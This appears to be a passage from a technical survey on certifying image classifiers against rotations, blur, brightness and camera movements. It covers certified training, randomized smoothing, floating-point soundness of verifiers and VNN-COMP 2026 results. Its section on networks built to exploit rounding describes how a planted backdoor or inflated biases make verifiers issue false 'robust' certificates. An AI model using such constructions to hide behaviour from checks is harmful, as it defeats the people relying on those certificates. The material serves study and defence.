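De Palma recovers some of the lost accuracy by using an adversarially trained network as a teacher. An extra term in the loss pulls the values in the new network's last hidden layer toward the teacher's. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, this raised average accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and the certified share from 63.5% to 64.4%. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with ε = 1/255, the method reached 28.6% accuracy and certified 14.1%. Its benefit at ε = 8/255 was small.

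### Training for rotations

All of these results concern ε-balls. Training for a feature such as rotation requires bounding the rotated pixels at every step, and DeepG was far too slow for that. It took 19 seconds to certify one MNIST image for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, so certifying each of the 60,000 training images once would take 13 days.

Yang and colleagues use simple intervals for the pixels and compute them much faster. For a given range of angles, the interpolation weights depend only on the positions of the pixels, so the program computes them once and reuses them for every image in a batch. More than 99% of these weights are zero, so the program stores only the nonzero ones. Certifying an MNIST image took 0.00045 seconds, including the time to compute the network's interval bounds.

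For each training batch, the program draws a random angle θ from the range and bounds the loss over the short interval from θ − ν to θ + ν. The training loss also includes the loss on the image rotated by exactly θ. Over many batches, the intervals cover the whole range. This matches the verifier, which also splits the range.

Yang and colleagues compared their networks with adversarially trained ones that DeepG certified. The DeepG figures cover 100 images, and theirs cover the full test sets of 10,000:

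| Change | Accuracy, adversarial training | Certified by DeepG | Accuracy, certified training | Certified by intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 99.1% | 86.0% | 99.1% | 94.2% |
| MNIST, scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness | 99.3% | 34.0% | 99.1% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 71.2% | 65.0% | 80.5% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2° and shearing ±2% | 68.5% | 39.0% | 70.1% | 51.0% |

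In the third row, the methods tie at 65% on the 100 images that DeepG used. DeepG has the tighter bounds, so these results suggest that training a network for a loose verifier helps more than applying a tight verifier to a network that wasn't trained for it. Networks trained for ε-balls instead did worse with the same geometric verifier.

The method also scales to Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images, but accuracy and the certified share are much lower there. For rotations of up to 5 degrees, the larger of two networks had an accuracy of 32.2% and a certified share of 17.4%.

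Yang and colleagues also trained networks to output a steering angle from a road photograph, and rotated the photographs by up to 2 degrees. With ordinary training, the verifier could only show that the output lay in the full range from −90 to 90 degrees. With certified training, the proven range was 5.4 degrees wide on average. The average error on unrotated photographs also fell, from 6.07 to 5.36 degrees, because the network was overfitting and the interval loss counteracted this. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, reduced the error further, to 4.85 degrees, but barely changed the proven range.

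### Voting over random changes

Randomized smoothing needs no bounds on the network's units. For a feature f, the smoothed classifier draws many random amounts t from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, then returns the class that the network D gives most often for the images f(x, t). Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the best-known version in 2019, which adds noise to every pixel. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) instead adds noise to the parameter of a transformation.

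Suppose that D returns class A with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B. If the feature is additive, meaning that changing an image by δ and then by t is the same as changing it once by δ + t, the certified radius follows in four steps:

1. If an attacker changes the image by δ, the vote runs over f(x, δ + t). The images come from the same path as before, but the bell curve of amounts is now centered on δ instead of 0.
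2. The worst case for class A is that D returns it for all amounts below some cutoff and for none above it, because a bell curve that moves to the right then takes as much probability as possible away from A. The cutoff is σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number lies below z. After the shift, A still has a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − δ/σ).
3. By the same argument, any other class now has a probability of at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + δ/σ).
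4. Class A is certain to win as long as the first of these numbers is larger than the second, which is true when

δ < σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.2, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.1 · (2.326 + 2.326), or about 0.465. It applies in both directions, so for brightness it covers both darker and brighter images. With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius falls to 0.256. Doubling σ would double the radius if the votes stayed the same, but stronger noise usually makes the network less certain.

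The proof doesn't depend on the internals of the network D, so D can have any architecture and any number of layers, as long as somebody can run it. But D has to classify the noisy images well. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that smoothed classifiers tend to perform poorly when the underlying network isn't robust to noise, and that training it on noisy images helps. So in practice, smoothing often involves retraining too.

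Clipping pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 breaks the addition rule. Raising a pixel of 0.9 by 0.3 and then lowering it by 0.3 gives 0.7 with clipping, instead of the original 0.9. Li and colleagues therefore certify brightness and contrast changes without clipping, so pixel values may leave this range. Their framework also covers Gaussian blur, which follows the addition rule if its parameter is the squared blur radius. Since blur cannot be negative, they draw the amounts from an exponential distribution, which let them certify more than normal noise did.

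### Rotation and scaling

Rotation isn't additive, because each rotation interpolates the pixel values again, so rotating an image twice doesn't give the same result as rotating it once by the total angle. The derivation above therefore fails at its first step, and *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* calls its basic method only a heuristic defense for rotation.

Li and colleagues put the noise on the pixels instead. Adding noise to pixels is additive, so the formula now gives a radius R in ℓ₂ distance. A single ball of that size around the original would cover only a tiny rotation. They cover the whole curve with many balls:

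1. Sample angles at equal steps across the range and rotate the image by each.
2. Take a vote around each rotated image, with noise on every pixel. All the votes must return the original class, and R is the smallest of their radii.
3. Compute an upper limit M on the distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest sampled one.
4. If M is less than R, the balls cover the entire curve, and the smoothed classifier returns the same class at every angle.

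To find M, the program samples more angles between the first ones and uses a Lipschitz constant to bound what happens between those. It only has to rotate the image to each extra angle, without collecting votes, so this takes little time. M doesn't depend on the network, so one calculation works for every network certified on that image.

The votes take much longer. Li and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 per angle, and one of their CIFAR-10 set-ups used 556 angles, so a single image could require up to about 5.6 million runs of the network. The actual number is usually far lower, because the program stops voting at an angle once it can show that the radius there exceeds M. It stops processing the image at the first angle that fails.

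With this method, Li and colleagues certified 30.4% of 500 ImageNet photographs for every rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of the same photographs correctly when they were unchanged. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier meaningful certificate against such changes on standard ImageNet. Certification took about 200 to 2,000 seconds per image. The table compares four changes on the same photographs.

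| Change | Noise on | Smoothed accuracy, unchanged images | Certified | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | the feature | 72.2% | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Blur, squared radius up to 36 | the feature | 59.2% | 51.6% | 8.2% |
| Rotation ±30° | the pixels | 46.2% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Scaling ±30% | the pixels | 50.8% | 26.4% | 49.8% |

Obtaining a certificate for brightness changes barely reduces accuracy. For rotation and scaling, the loss is large, because pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 hides much of the picture. The smoothed classifier got 36.4% of the photographs right when the same attacks scaled them, compared with 49.8% for the ordinary network. It has a proof for 26.4%, and the ordinary network has none, but anyone who cares only about these attacks would do better without smoothing. Smoothing helps if the attacker can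 also change brightness. Under rotation and brightness changes together, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 21.2%, below the 26.8% that Li and colleagues certified.

Less noise doesn't solve the problem. At σ = 0.25, accuracy on unchanged photographs rose to 55.6%, but the certified share for rotation dropped to 9.8% because the balls were too small. At σ = 1, the certified share was 20.0%, limited by votes that were too uncertain.

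Later work has applied smoothing to other tasks and tried to reduce the computation it needs. *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (2026) smooths over pixel and geometric changes to certify a watermark detector. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still describes the need for tens or hundreds of thousands of samples per input as a main obstacle. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes proxy certificates that take less computation and have marginal guarantees, which in statistics usually means guarantees that hold on average over inputs, not for each one.

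*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) replaces pixel noise with generated views of the object in a radar image from other positions, and the classifier votes on those views. With the same number of votes, this withstood attacks much better than pixel noise did, and accuracy on unattacked images also rose. Generating the views takes more computation, and withstanding attacks does not certify robustness.

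### What a vote guarantees

A program estimates the probabilities in the radius formula from a limited number of votes. *Position* (2025) writes the formula with cautious estimates, a low one for p_A and a high one for p_B. The user chooses how often these estimates may be wrong. Li and colleagues allow an error probability of 0.1%.

The number of votes therefore limits the radius, even if the votes are unanimous. If every vote is for "cat" and the permitted error is 0.1%, the lower bound on p_A after 1,000 votes is 0.9931, which gives a radius of 0.49 with σ = 0.2. After 100,000 votes, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 0.76.

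Yang and colleagues object that such methods are unsound, since they may certify a range that contains an adversarial example, and consider this potentially unacceptable in safety-critical uses. The objection is right in principle, but the error probability can be made much smaller with little loss of radius. In the example with 100,000 votes, reducing it from one in a thousand to one in a million only shrinks the radius from 0.76 to 0.73. *Robust Privacy* (2026) also distinguishes deterministic certificates from those obtained by smoothing, whose probability of failure is at most a value the user chooses.

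Their other objection seems more serious for a car or a rover. The certificate covers the vote, not a single run of the network, so the system has to run the network up to 10,000 times on every image. A network from certified training runs once per image. On CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10 degrees, Li and colleagues certified 70.6% of 500 images with smoothing, and Yang and colleagues certified 63.2% of the full test set with certified training. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different networks and Li and colleagues also black out everything outside a central circle. But smoothing's advantage here looks small for so many extra runs.

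A smoothed classifier can also abstain. If 510 of 1,000 votes are for "cat" and 490 for "dog", the cautious estimate for "cat" is about 0.46, so the program cannot determine which class would win in the long run. It then returns no class, which is equivalent to "unknown". More votes can resolve this. With 51,000 of 100,000 votes for "cat", the estimate rises to about 0.505 and the program returns "cat", but with σ = 0.2 the certified radius is only about 0.003, so an image can have an answer without a useful certificate. If the radius is smaller than the diameter the user needs, robustness also remains undecided, since the vote may well stay the same beyond that radius.

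A network still classifies an image when its verifier returns "unknown", but a smoothed classifier that abstains gives no classification, so the designers of a system that relies on it, such as a self-driving car, have to decide what the system does next. *Certified Circuits* (2026) includes abstention in its definition of a certificate, which requires the model to return either the same prediction throughout the radius or none.

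Abstentions also affect the average certified radius. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026), which tests image classifiers that base their predictions on named concepts, averages only over images that the smoothed classifier got right, which leaves out abstentions. If two images have radii of 0.5 and 0.1 and the classifier abstains on a third, the average is 0.3, but it would be 0.2 if the abstention counted as a radius of zero. In some of the paper's tests, stronger noise raised the reported average even though the classifier got fewer images right. Li and colleagues report the share of all test images that are both classified correctly and certified, which doesn't have this problem.

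## Can an answer of "robust" be wrong?

A smoothed classifier's certificate has a small, known chance of being wrong. A sound verifier is never wrong in theory, but in practice it can answer "robust" for a network that has an adversarial example. Soundness proofs usually assume exact arithmetic with real numbers, whereas computers round the result of almost every operation, both when they run the network and when they run the verifier. Verifiers also have bugs, and the neighborhood they are given may leave out some of the images it should contain.

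### Rounding near the decision boundary

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant binary digits, 11 in float16, 24 in float32 and 53 in float64. The computer rounds the result of each operation to the nearest number the format can store. Just above 1, float16 numbers are about 0.001 apart and float32 numbers about 0.0000001.

This can change the classification in the earlier one-pixel network whose margin, 1.000004 + h₁ − h₂ − h₃, is 0.000004 at every brightness. Float16 cannot store 1.000004, so the constant becomes 1. When the pixel is x′ = 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012, h₁ = 0 and h₃ = 2x′ ≈ 0.00024. The exact value of h₂ = 1 − 2x′ is about 0.99976, halfway between two float16 numbers, and the computer rounds it to 1. Adding from left to right gives 1 + 0 − 1 − 0.00024 = −0.00024. The network misclassifies this pixel, although a proof in real arithmetic shows that the network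 is robust.

The result also depends on the order of operations. If the computer subtracts h₃ before h₂, then 1 − 0.00024 also rounds to 1, and the computed margin is exactly 0. Processors that add many numbers in parallel use different orders, so one network can produce slightly different scores on different hardware. In float32, the rounding errors in this example are far smaller than 0.000004, and the margin stays positive.

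Errors this small rarely matter at a fixed diameter, because most margins are much larger. A search for the largest certifiable diameter approaches the decision boundary, because it continues until the verifier's lower bound is barely positive. Even there, if the margin falls by 1 per unit of brightness, an error of 0.000001 in the margin changes the certified diameter by only 0.000001. Rounding becomes a serious problem when the network amplifies the errors.

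### Networks built to exploit rounding

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network in which a rounding error changes the verifier's answer. One unit computes ω − ω + 1, where ω is larger than 2⁵³, or about 9 × 10¹⁵. The result is 1 in that order but 0 in the order ω + 1 − ω, because float64 loses the 1 when adding it to such a large number. The running network adds the 1 last and gets the right value. The verifier's solver sets its own order and gets 0, so the verifier misses all the inputs that belong to the other class.

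They ran MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, on 8,500 versions of this network with three solvers. Every version had an adversarial example, but MIPVerify returned "robust" every time with all three solvers.

Weights as large as ω are easy to spot, so Zombori and colleagues also spread them over 20 or 50 layers. For ω = 2⁵⁴, the weights then average only about 6.5 or 2.1. These networks still fooled MIPVerify with all three solvers in 92 to 99% of cases, and always for larger ω. Such a network can be added to a digit classifier as a backdoor. It does nothing while the top left pixel is black, as in every MNIST image. When that pixel is brighter than 0.05, the attacker controls the classification, and the verifier does not detect this. Changing the weights very slightly defeats this attack, but they expect that other attacks are possible.

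*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes a later attack by Szász and colleagues (2025). The computing environment, such as the order of additions or the number format, triggers this attack, rather than anything in the image. A network with such a trigger could behave correctly on the developer's machine and fail on the computer in the car.

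Murray attacked a certifier that he had helped to write. It accepts an image if the predicted class's margin over each other class is larger than L · ε, where L is an upper bound on how fast that margin can change. The certifier has a formal proof of correctness and calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own, but the networks run in float32. L usually overstates how fast the margin changes, and this slack might absorb the network's rounding errors.

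Murray found false certificates when he tested networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). For each of them, he found 30 certified images with a differently classified image inside the certified radius. These radii were only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ in ℓ₂ distance. At the usual radii for these networks, from 0.141 to 0.3, he found no false certificates among the test images.

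Murray then added 10⁶ to the bias of every unit in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and L doesn't depend on biases, so the certifier's results stay the same. But float32 numbers near 10⁶ are 0.0625 apart, so adding the bias effectively rounds a value of 0.3 to 0.3125, and the output layer adds up many such errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found an image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes to the other two networks led to 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the certified images. His search can miss cases, so the true numbers may be higher.

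How much rounding matters therefore depends largely on who supplied the weights. Rounding seems to be a minor concern if the user trained the network in the ordinary way and runs it in float32. But if the network comes from a stranger, a certificate that assumes real arithmetic may be false even at radii used in practice.

### What counts as a counterexample

Rounding also makes it harder to decide which of two verifiers is right. Suppose the brightness limit is 0.2 and a network fails only at 0.20005 and above. One verifier proves the network robust up to 0.2. Another returns the misclassified image at 0.20005, and a referee accepts it because the rules allow an error of 0.0001. Both answers count as correct, although they contradict each other.

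This was possible in earlier years of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers that allowed a tolerance of this kind. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a stricter rule. The input must now satisfy the original constraints exactly. The organizers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and check the outputs:

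- If the outputs violate the claimed property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof is wrong.
- If they violate it only when the organizers allow an error of 10⁻⁴, the result is "correct with tolerance". An example is a margin of 0.00005, where a true violation requires zero or less. The tool gets full points, but the organizers don't use its answer to penalize tools that claimed a proof.

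Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so an input extremely close to the boundary may be a counterexample in one environment and not in another. Fixing the environment makes the decision reproducible, but the decision may not hold in real arithmetic or on other hardware.

The organizers counted 1,135 incorrect results or missing counterexamples across eight of the 13 tools. Most came from one tool, Agate, whose developer reports a last-minute bug in the code that outputs counterexamples. The total is therefore a poor measure of how often verifiers claim false proofs.

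A false proof can also go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. One competitor, SobolBox, searches for violations by sampling and optimization, and it answers "robust" if the range of outputs it has found contains none. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The organizers credited it with 204 of them, none of which has a proof, and counted only two incorrect results of any kind. Most of the 204 may well be true.

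### Planted counterexamples

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test verifiers on neighborhoods known to contain a counterexample. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points by a small margin and to resist attacks everywhere else. They then ran strong attacks, including one with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and kept only the 206 points that the attacks failed to find. A verifier that answers "robust" for any of these neighborhoods has a bug.

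Three of the four verifiers tested gave wrong answers of "robust". One of the networks uses average pooling, which replaces small squares of values with their averages. On this network, when splitting on neurons, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both answered "robust" for all nine neighborhoods with planted counterexamples. Both compute bounds with the library auto_LiRPA, which treated the squares as always lying edge to edge. In this network they didn't, so the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of a third verifier, Marabou, answered "robust" for 90% of the planted cases on one vision transformer and 100% on another. The cause is still unknown.

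The shared library matters because researchers often check a verifier by comparing its answers with those of other verifiers. If two verifiers use the same code to compute their bounds, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

The networks in SoundnessBench have at most 75 inputs. Zhou and colleagues kept them small because verifiers often fail to finish on larger ones, which would leave bugs hidden. A verifier can pass all the tests and still have a bug in a type of layer the tests don't include. Zhou and colleagues also mix in neighborhoods without planted counterexamples, so that developers can't assume that "robust" is always wrong. But the version in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) had a counterexample in every case. Another benchmark in the 2026 competition, SAT ReLU, turns 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable logic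 puzzles into networks, so the right answer is known for both kinds.

Users can plant a counterexample for a single feature. If a grid search finds that the smallest margin is 0.3, they can lower the original class's score by 0.301 through its bias. The network then misclassifies the input at that value of δ, and a verifier that still answers "robust" has a bug or has received the wrong neighborhood.

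### When the neighborhood is wrong

The VNN-COMP benchmark MetaRoom concerns small movements of an indoor robot's camera. Another program calculates a lower and an upper limit for each pixel from the possible camera positions, and the verifier receives only these limits. If that program misses a position where a pixel is brighter than its upper limit, the proof is still correct for images within the limits, but it doesn't cover the image from that position. Pixel limits fitted to sampled angles have the same problem until a Lipschitz bound corrects them.

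The feature function in the verifier can also differ from the software that produces the images, for example in its interpolation rule. Even if the formulas match, rounding can change the image, because ordinary image files store only 256 levels per color value. Raising contrast by 20% turns level 101 into 121.2, which the file stores as 121. The stored image can therefore differ from the certified curve by up to half a level in every pixel, or about 0.002 on a 0-to-1 scale.

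In the earlier linear example with 3,072 inputs, errors of this size would lower the margin by 0.6 if they all pushed it in the same direction. If their signs were random, they would typically change it by about 0.006. A verifier can account for these errors by letting each pixel vary by half a level around the feature function's output, but this loosens its bounds.

### Proofs that account for rounding

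A verifier's bounds stay valid despite its own rounding errors if it always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT rounds this way, and its developers say it is sound under floating-point rounding on ordinary processors. The bounds need an extra allowance to cover the network's rounding errors as well.

GPUPoly, the verifier that VeeP uses, adds such an allowance at every multiplication in its analysis. Murray's new certifier instead calculates how far rounding could move the margin anywhere in the neighborhood, and requires the margin to exceed L · ε by that amount. The table compares the two on five networks, including two for EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. It gives the percentage of test images that each tool certifies and the network classifies correctly:

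| Network | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, float32 | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

The comparison favors GPUPoly, because Murray gave it smaller neighborhoods and left out some of its float32 rounding errors. In its standard float32 mode, GPUPoly still certified almost nothing on four of the five networks. In float64, neither tool lost any certificates by accounting for rounding. Running the network in float64 therefore avoids the loss, but it doubles the memory needed to store the network's numbers. In float16, neither tool certified anything.

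Murray's certifier takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop. It rejected all the false certificates he had found, and it certified no images at the usual radii on the networks with enlarged biases. But so far it handles only fully connected networks and ℓ₂ balls, so it can't replace a verifier for neighborhoods defined by features.

A formally verified certifier can still issue false certificates if its proof assumes the wrong arithmetic, as Murray's first attack showed. With exact fractions, the older certifier needed tens of hours to compute the constants for the CIFAR-10 network. The new one uses float64, tracks its rounding errors and takes 19.5 seconds. Murray checked the new theory with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but the Python program that applies the theory has no such proof.

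Some verifiers write out a proof of each answer, which a separate program can check. For the one-pixel network split on h₂, the proof has two cases. The checker only has to confirm that together they cover every brightness and that each lower bound follows from the network's equations. If a bug in the verifier produces a wrong bound, the checker rejects the proof. The checker's work grows with the number of cases, and it still accepts a correct proof for the wrong feature formula. Zhou and colleagues point out that each of these methods is designed for a particular verifier, so they can't check the answers of most other tools. VNN-COMP currently requires evidence only for counterexamples, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs of "robust" answers as a longer-term goal.

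## How far do feature certificates reach in practice?

Verifiers now solve most of the problems in their yearly competition, VNN-COMP, but the image changes in those problems are usually tiny. They proved a much smaller share of cases in two recent applications, a runway classifier and a wildfire detector, where the changes matter to the people who use the systems.

### The 2026 competition

In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 problems and six further benchmarks with 245 problems. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property to prove and a time limit. Researchers propose the benchmarks, and the competing teams vote on which count toward the main ranking. Each team chooses one of three cloud computers that cost about the same to rent.

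A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and −150 points for a wrong answer. If every wrong answer were detected, guessing "robust" would raise a tool's expected score only if the guess was right more than 93.75% of the time. The best tool on each benchmark then scores 100 and the others score proportionally less, so a benchmark with 12 problems counts as much as one with 1,080.

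α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points. It solved 94% of the main problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points, PyRAT third with 1,814 and NeuralSAT fourth with 1,726. NeuralSAT solved 963 of 1,080 problems on a benchmark of sentence classifiers, but penalties of 12,900 points for 86 wrong answers or missing counterexamples reduced its score there to zero.

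Vibecheck is a newcomer that its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The organizers recorded no wrong answers from it in the main ranking. SuperSimple, another newcomer, is deliberately basic. It runs a gradient attack and then tries linear bounds without any splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs, so the more elaborate methods help mainly with proofs.

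α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The scoring was the same, but there were only seven ranked tools and 16 main benchmarks. The totals for the two years are not comparable, because they depend on the number of benchmarks and on how well the other tools do. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

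### What the tools proved about images

The table shows the winner's results on the main image benchmarks. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and YOLO is an object detector.

| Benchmark | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
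| Networks from certified training | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Fully connected networks (CORA) | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| YOLO, simplified | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| MetaRoom | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |

These shares do not describe typical images, because the people who proposed the benchmarks selected the problems. For CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and the vision transformers, they removed images that a simple verifier can certify. The allowed changes to the images are also small. For the vision transformers, ε is 1/255, or one brightness step. VGG16 has 138 million parameters, but some of its 18 problems allow changes to only one pixel.

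A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than any other tool. The proofs may be correct, but the benchmark is a poor test of that because its designers removed nearly all images with known adversarial examples. They warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. On two other benchmarks, the organizers counted ten wrong answers or missing counterexamples from ACT.

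Timeouts can obscure comparisons between the networks from certified training. Before the competition, the benchmark's designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, it certified 66.0% of the images on one network and left 6.6% undecided, compared with 60.3% and 14.3% on a wider version of that network. The true share of robust images could therefore be anywhere from 66.0 to 72.6% for the first network and from 60.3 to 74.6% for the wider one, so it is unclear which is more robust.

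### Camera movements of a hundredth of a millimeter

Most of these benchmarks use ε-balls. MetaRoom is closer to a feature neighborhood, because its images come from moving a camera. Its networks recognize 20 kinds of indoor objects in pictures of 32 by 56 pixels. The camera moves forward or backward, or turns sideways, by amounts such as 0.00001 meters or 0.00025 degrees. A separate program finds the range of values for each pixel by projecting a dense cloud of colored points onto the image from each camera position.

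Three tools solved 99 of the 100 problems, but the movements are far smaller than any a robot would detect. If the picture spans 60 degrees, a turn of 0.00025 degrees shifts it by about 1/4,000 of a pixel. This can still change some pixels abruptly, because each pixel takes the color of the nearest point that lands in it, and a point near a pixel's edge may cross into the next pixel.

A range of 0.01 millimeters in either direction is 0.02 millimeters wide, so covering 10 centimeters would take 5,000 such ranges. At ten seconds each, checking them would take about 14 hours for one picture and one kind of movement. The six refuted problems are hard to interpret because the verifier worked with boxes and its counterexamples may be spurious.

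### A runway classifier

In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Jean-Guillaume Durand and colleagues at Joby Aviation and Safe Intelligence allowed much larger camera movements. Their network decides whether the runway is visible in an aircraft's camera image, which helps the pilot decide whether to continue the approach or go around. They chose a task of low criticality, in line with current guidance from aviation regulators. The network was trained on LARD, a dataset of landing approach images, but not trained for robustness.

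Using linear bounds on the pixels, the verifier VENUS certified 16% of the test images for movements of 10 centimeters and 1% for rotations of 1 degree.

Rotation was probably harder because a small turn shifts a distant runway in the image much more than a small sideways movement does. If the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and the runway is 1 kilometer away, moving sideways by 10 centimeters shifts the runway by 0.1 pixels, while turning by 1 degree shifts it by about 17 pixels. Sideways movement shifts indoor objects more because they are much closer to the camera. This makes the 10 centimeters less impressive than they look next to MetaRoom's hundredth of a millimeter.

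Durand and colleagues conclude that the network has limited robustness and that the study exposes practical vulnerabilities. The low certified shares alone don't establish this, because some of VENUS's counterexamples may be spurious and some runs may have reached the time limit. If most of the pictures were taken from far away, it would be surprising for a shift of a fraction of a pixel to fool the network on 84% of them. Running the network on pictures from many camera positions would help distinguish the network's failures from the verifier's.

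They also tested networks from earlier competitions on 100 images from each of three datasets. The table gives the percentage of images certified:

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, up to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, up to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, up to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, up to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, up to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
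| Vertical, up to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

Results were best for roll and sideways movement. In this setup, roll rotates the picture and sideways movement shears it, and training often includes such changes. On the traffic signs, 178 runs timed out, so the zeros partly reflect the time limit. Durand and colleagues say the usual remedy for large movements is to split the range into smaller intervals.

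### A wildfire detector

*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the Hebrew University and the defense company Elbit Systems, studies an infrared system that detects wildfires from the air. One network picks out suspicious spots in the images. The paper verifies a second network, which has 92,481 parameters and scores a 25-by-25-pixel crop from two consecutive frames. The system raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold τ. The backgrounds come from real flights, and a simulator adds a fire to the second frame only.

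The first property is that a stronger fire must not lower the score. If b is the background, t the pattern of the fire and α its strength, the second frame is b + αt. This is a feature function with one parameter, and a linear feature layer computes it exactly. For every α from 1 to 2, the score must be at least as high as at α = 1. This requirement is weaker than making the score rise steadily with α, because a score that goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and back to 0.6 satisfies it.

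α,β-CROWN settled all 2,011 cases, each in under five minutes on one processor. It proved the property for 1,134 backgrounds (56%) and found counterexamples for 877 (44%). Refaeli and colleagues don't report how far the score fell in those 877 cases. A drop from 0.99 to 0.98 violates the property but would rarely cost an alert.

The second property concerns blur. A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, but the sensor's optics spread its energy over a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. The pattern depends on four numbers: the fire's two coordinates within the central pixel, its intensity, and a blur parameter that varies between sensors. The score has to reach τ for every combination of these numbers within their limits.

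The sensor's manufacturer supplies a function that computes the blur, but it contains operations that verifiers don't support. Refaeli and colleagues therefore trained a small network with 18,521 parameters to imitate it. They placed this network in front of the detector, with a fixed layer in between that adds the patch to the background.

This property was much harder to verify. With a GPU and a four-hour limit per case, α,β-CROWN proved 548 cases, refuted 212 and timed out on 1,251. (These add up to 2,011, although the paper's setup description mentions 1,698.) Finding a counterexample took 44 seconds on average, and completing a proof took 2.2 hours. The paper's average of 2,188 seconds over all cases leaves out the time spent on timeouts. Counting four hours for each timeout raises the average to about 3.1 hours and the total to more than 6,200 hours.

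The 548 proofs cover the patches that the imitating network produces, not those from the manufacturer's function. Refaeli and colleagues compared the two on data held out from training, and the error was below the sensor's noise level. The error could still be larger at settings they did not test. A small error matters more when the score is close to τ, and the property only requires the score to reach τ. The comparison with sensor noise is also less reassuring because the proofs don't allow for noise of that size.

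One remedy is to prove that the imitation is never wrong by more than some amount e, then let each of the 25 pixels vary by e around the imitation's output. A proof about the detector would then also cover the manufacturer's function, but it would be harder to obtain because the pixels could vary more. Refaeli and colleagues plan to verify the blur network in future work. Counterexamples are easier to check, because anyone with the manufacturer's function can compute the real patch for the same four numbers and run the detector on it.

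### When the feature function is learned

The blur network imitates a function that already exists. Many other changes, such as a different background or different weather, have no known formula, but a generative model can learn them from examples. The model is a network g that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. The verifier uses g as the feature layer and proves a property for every z in some range.

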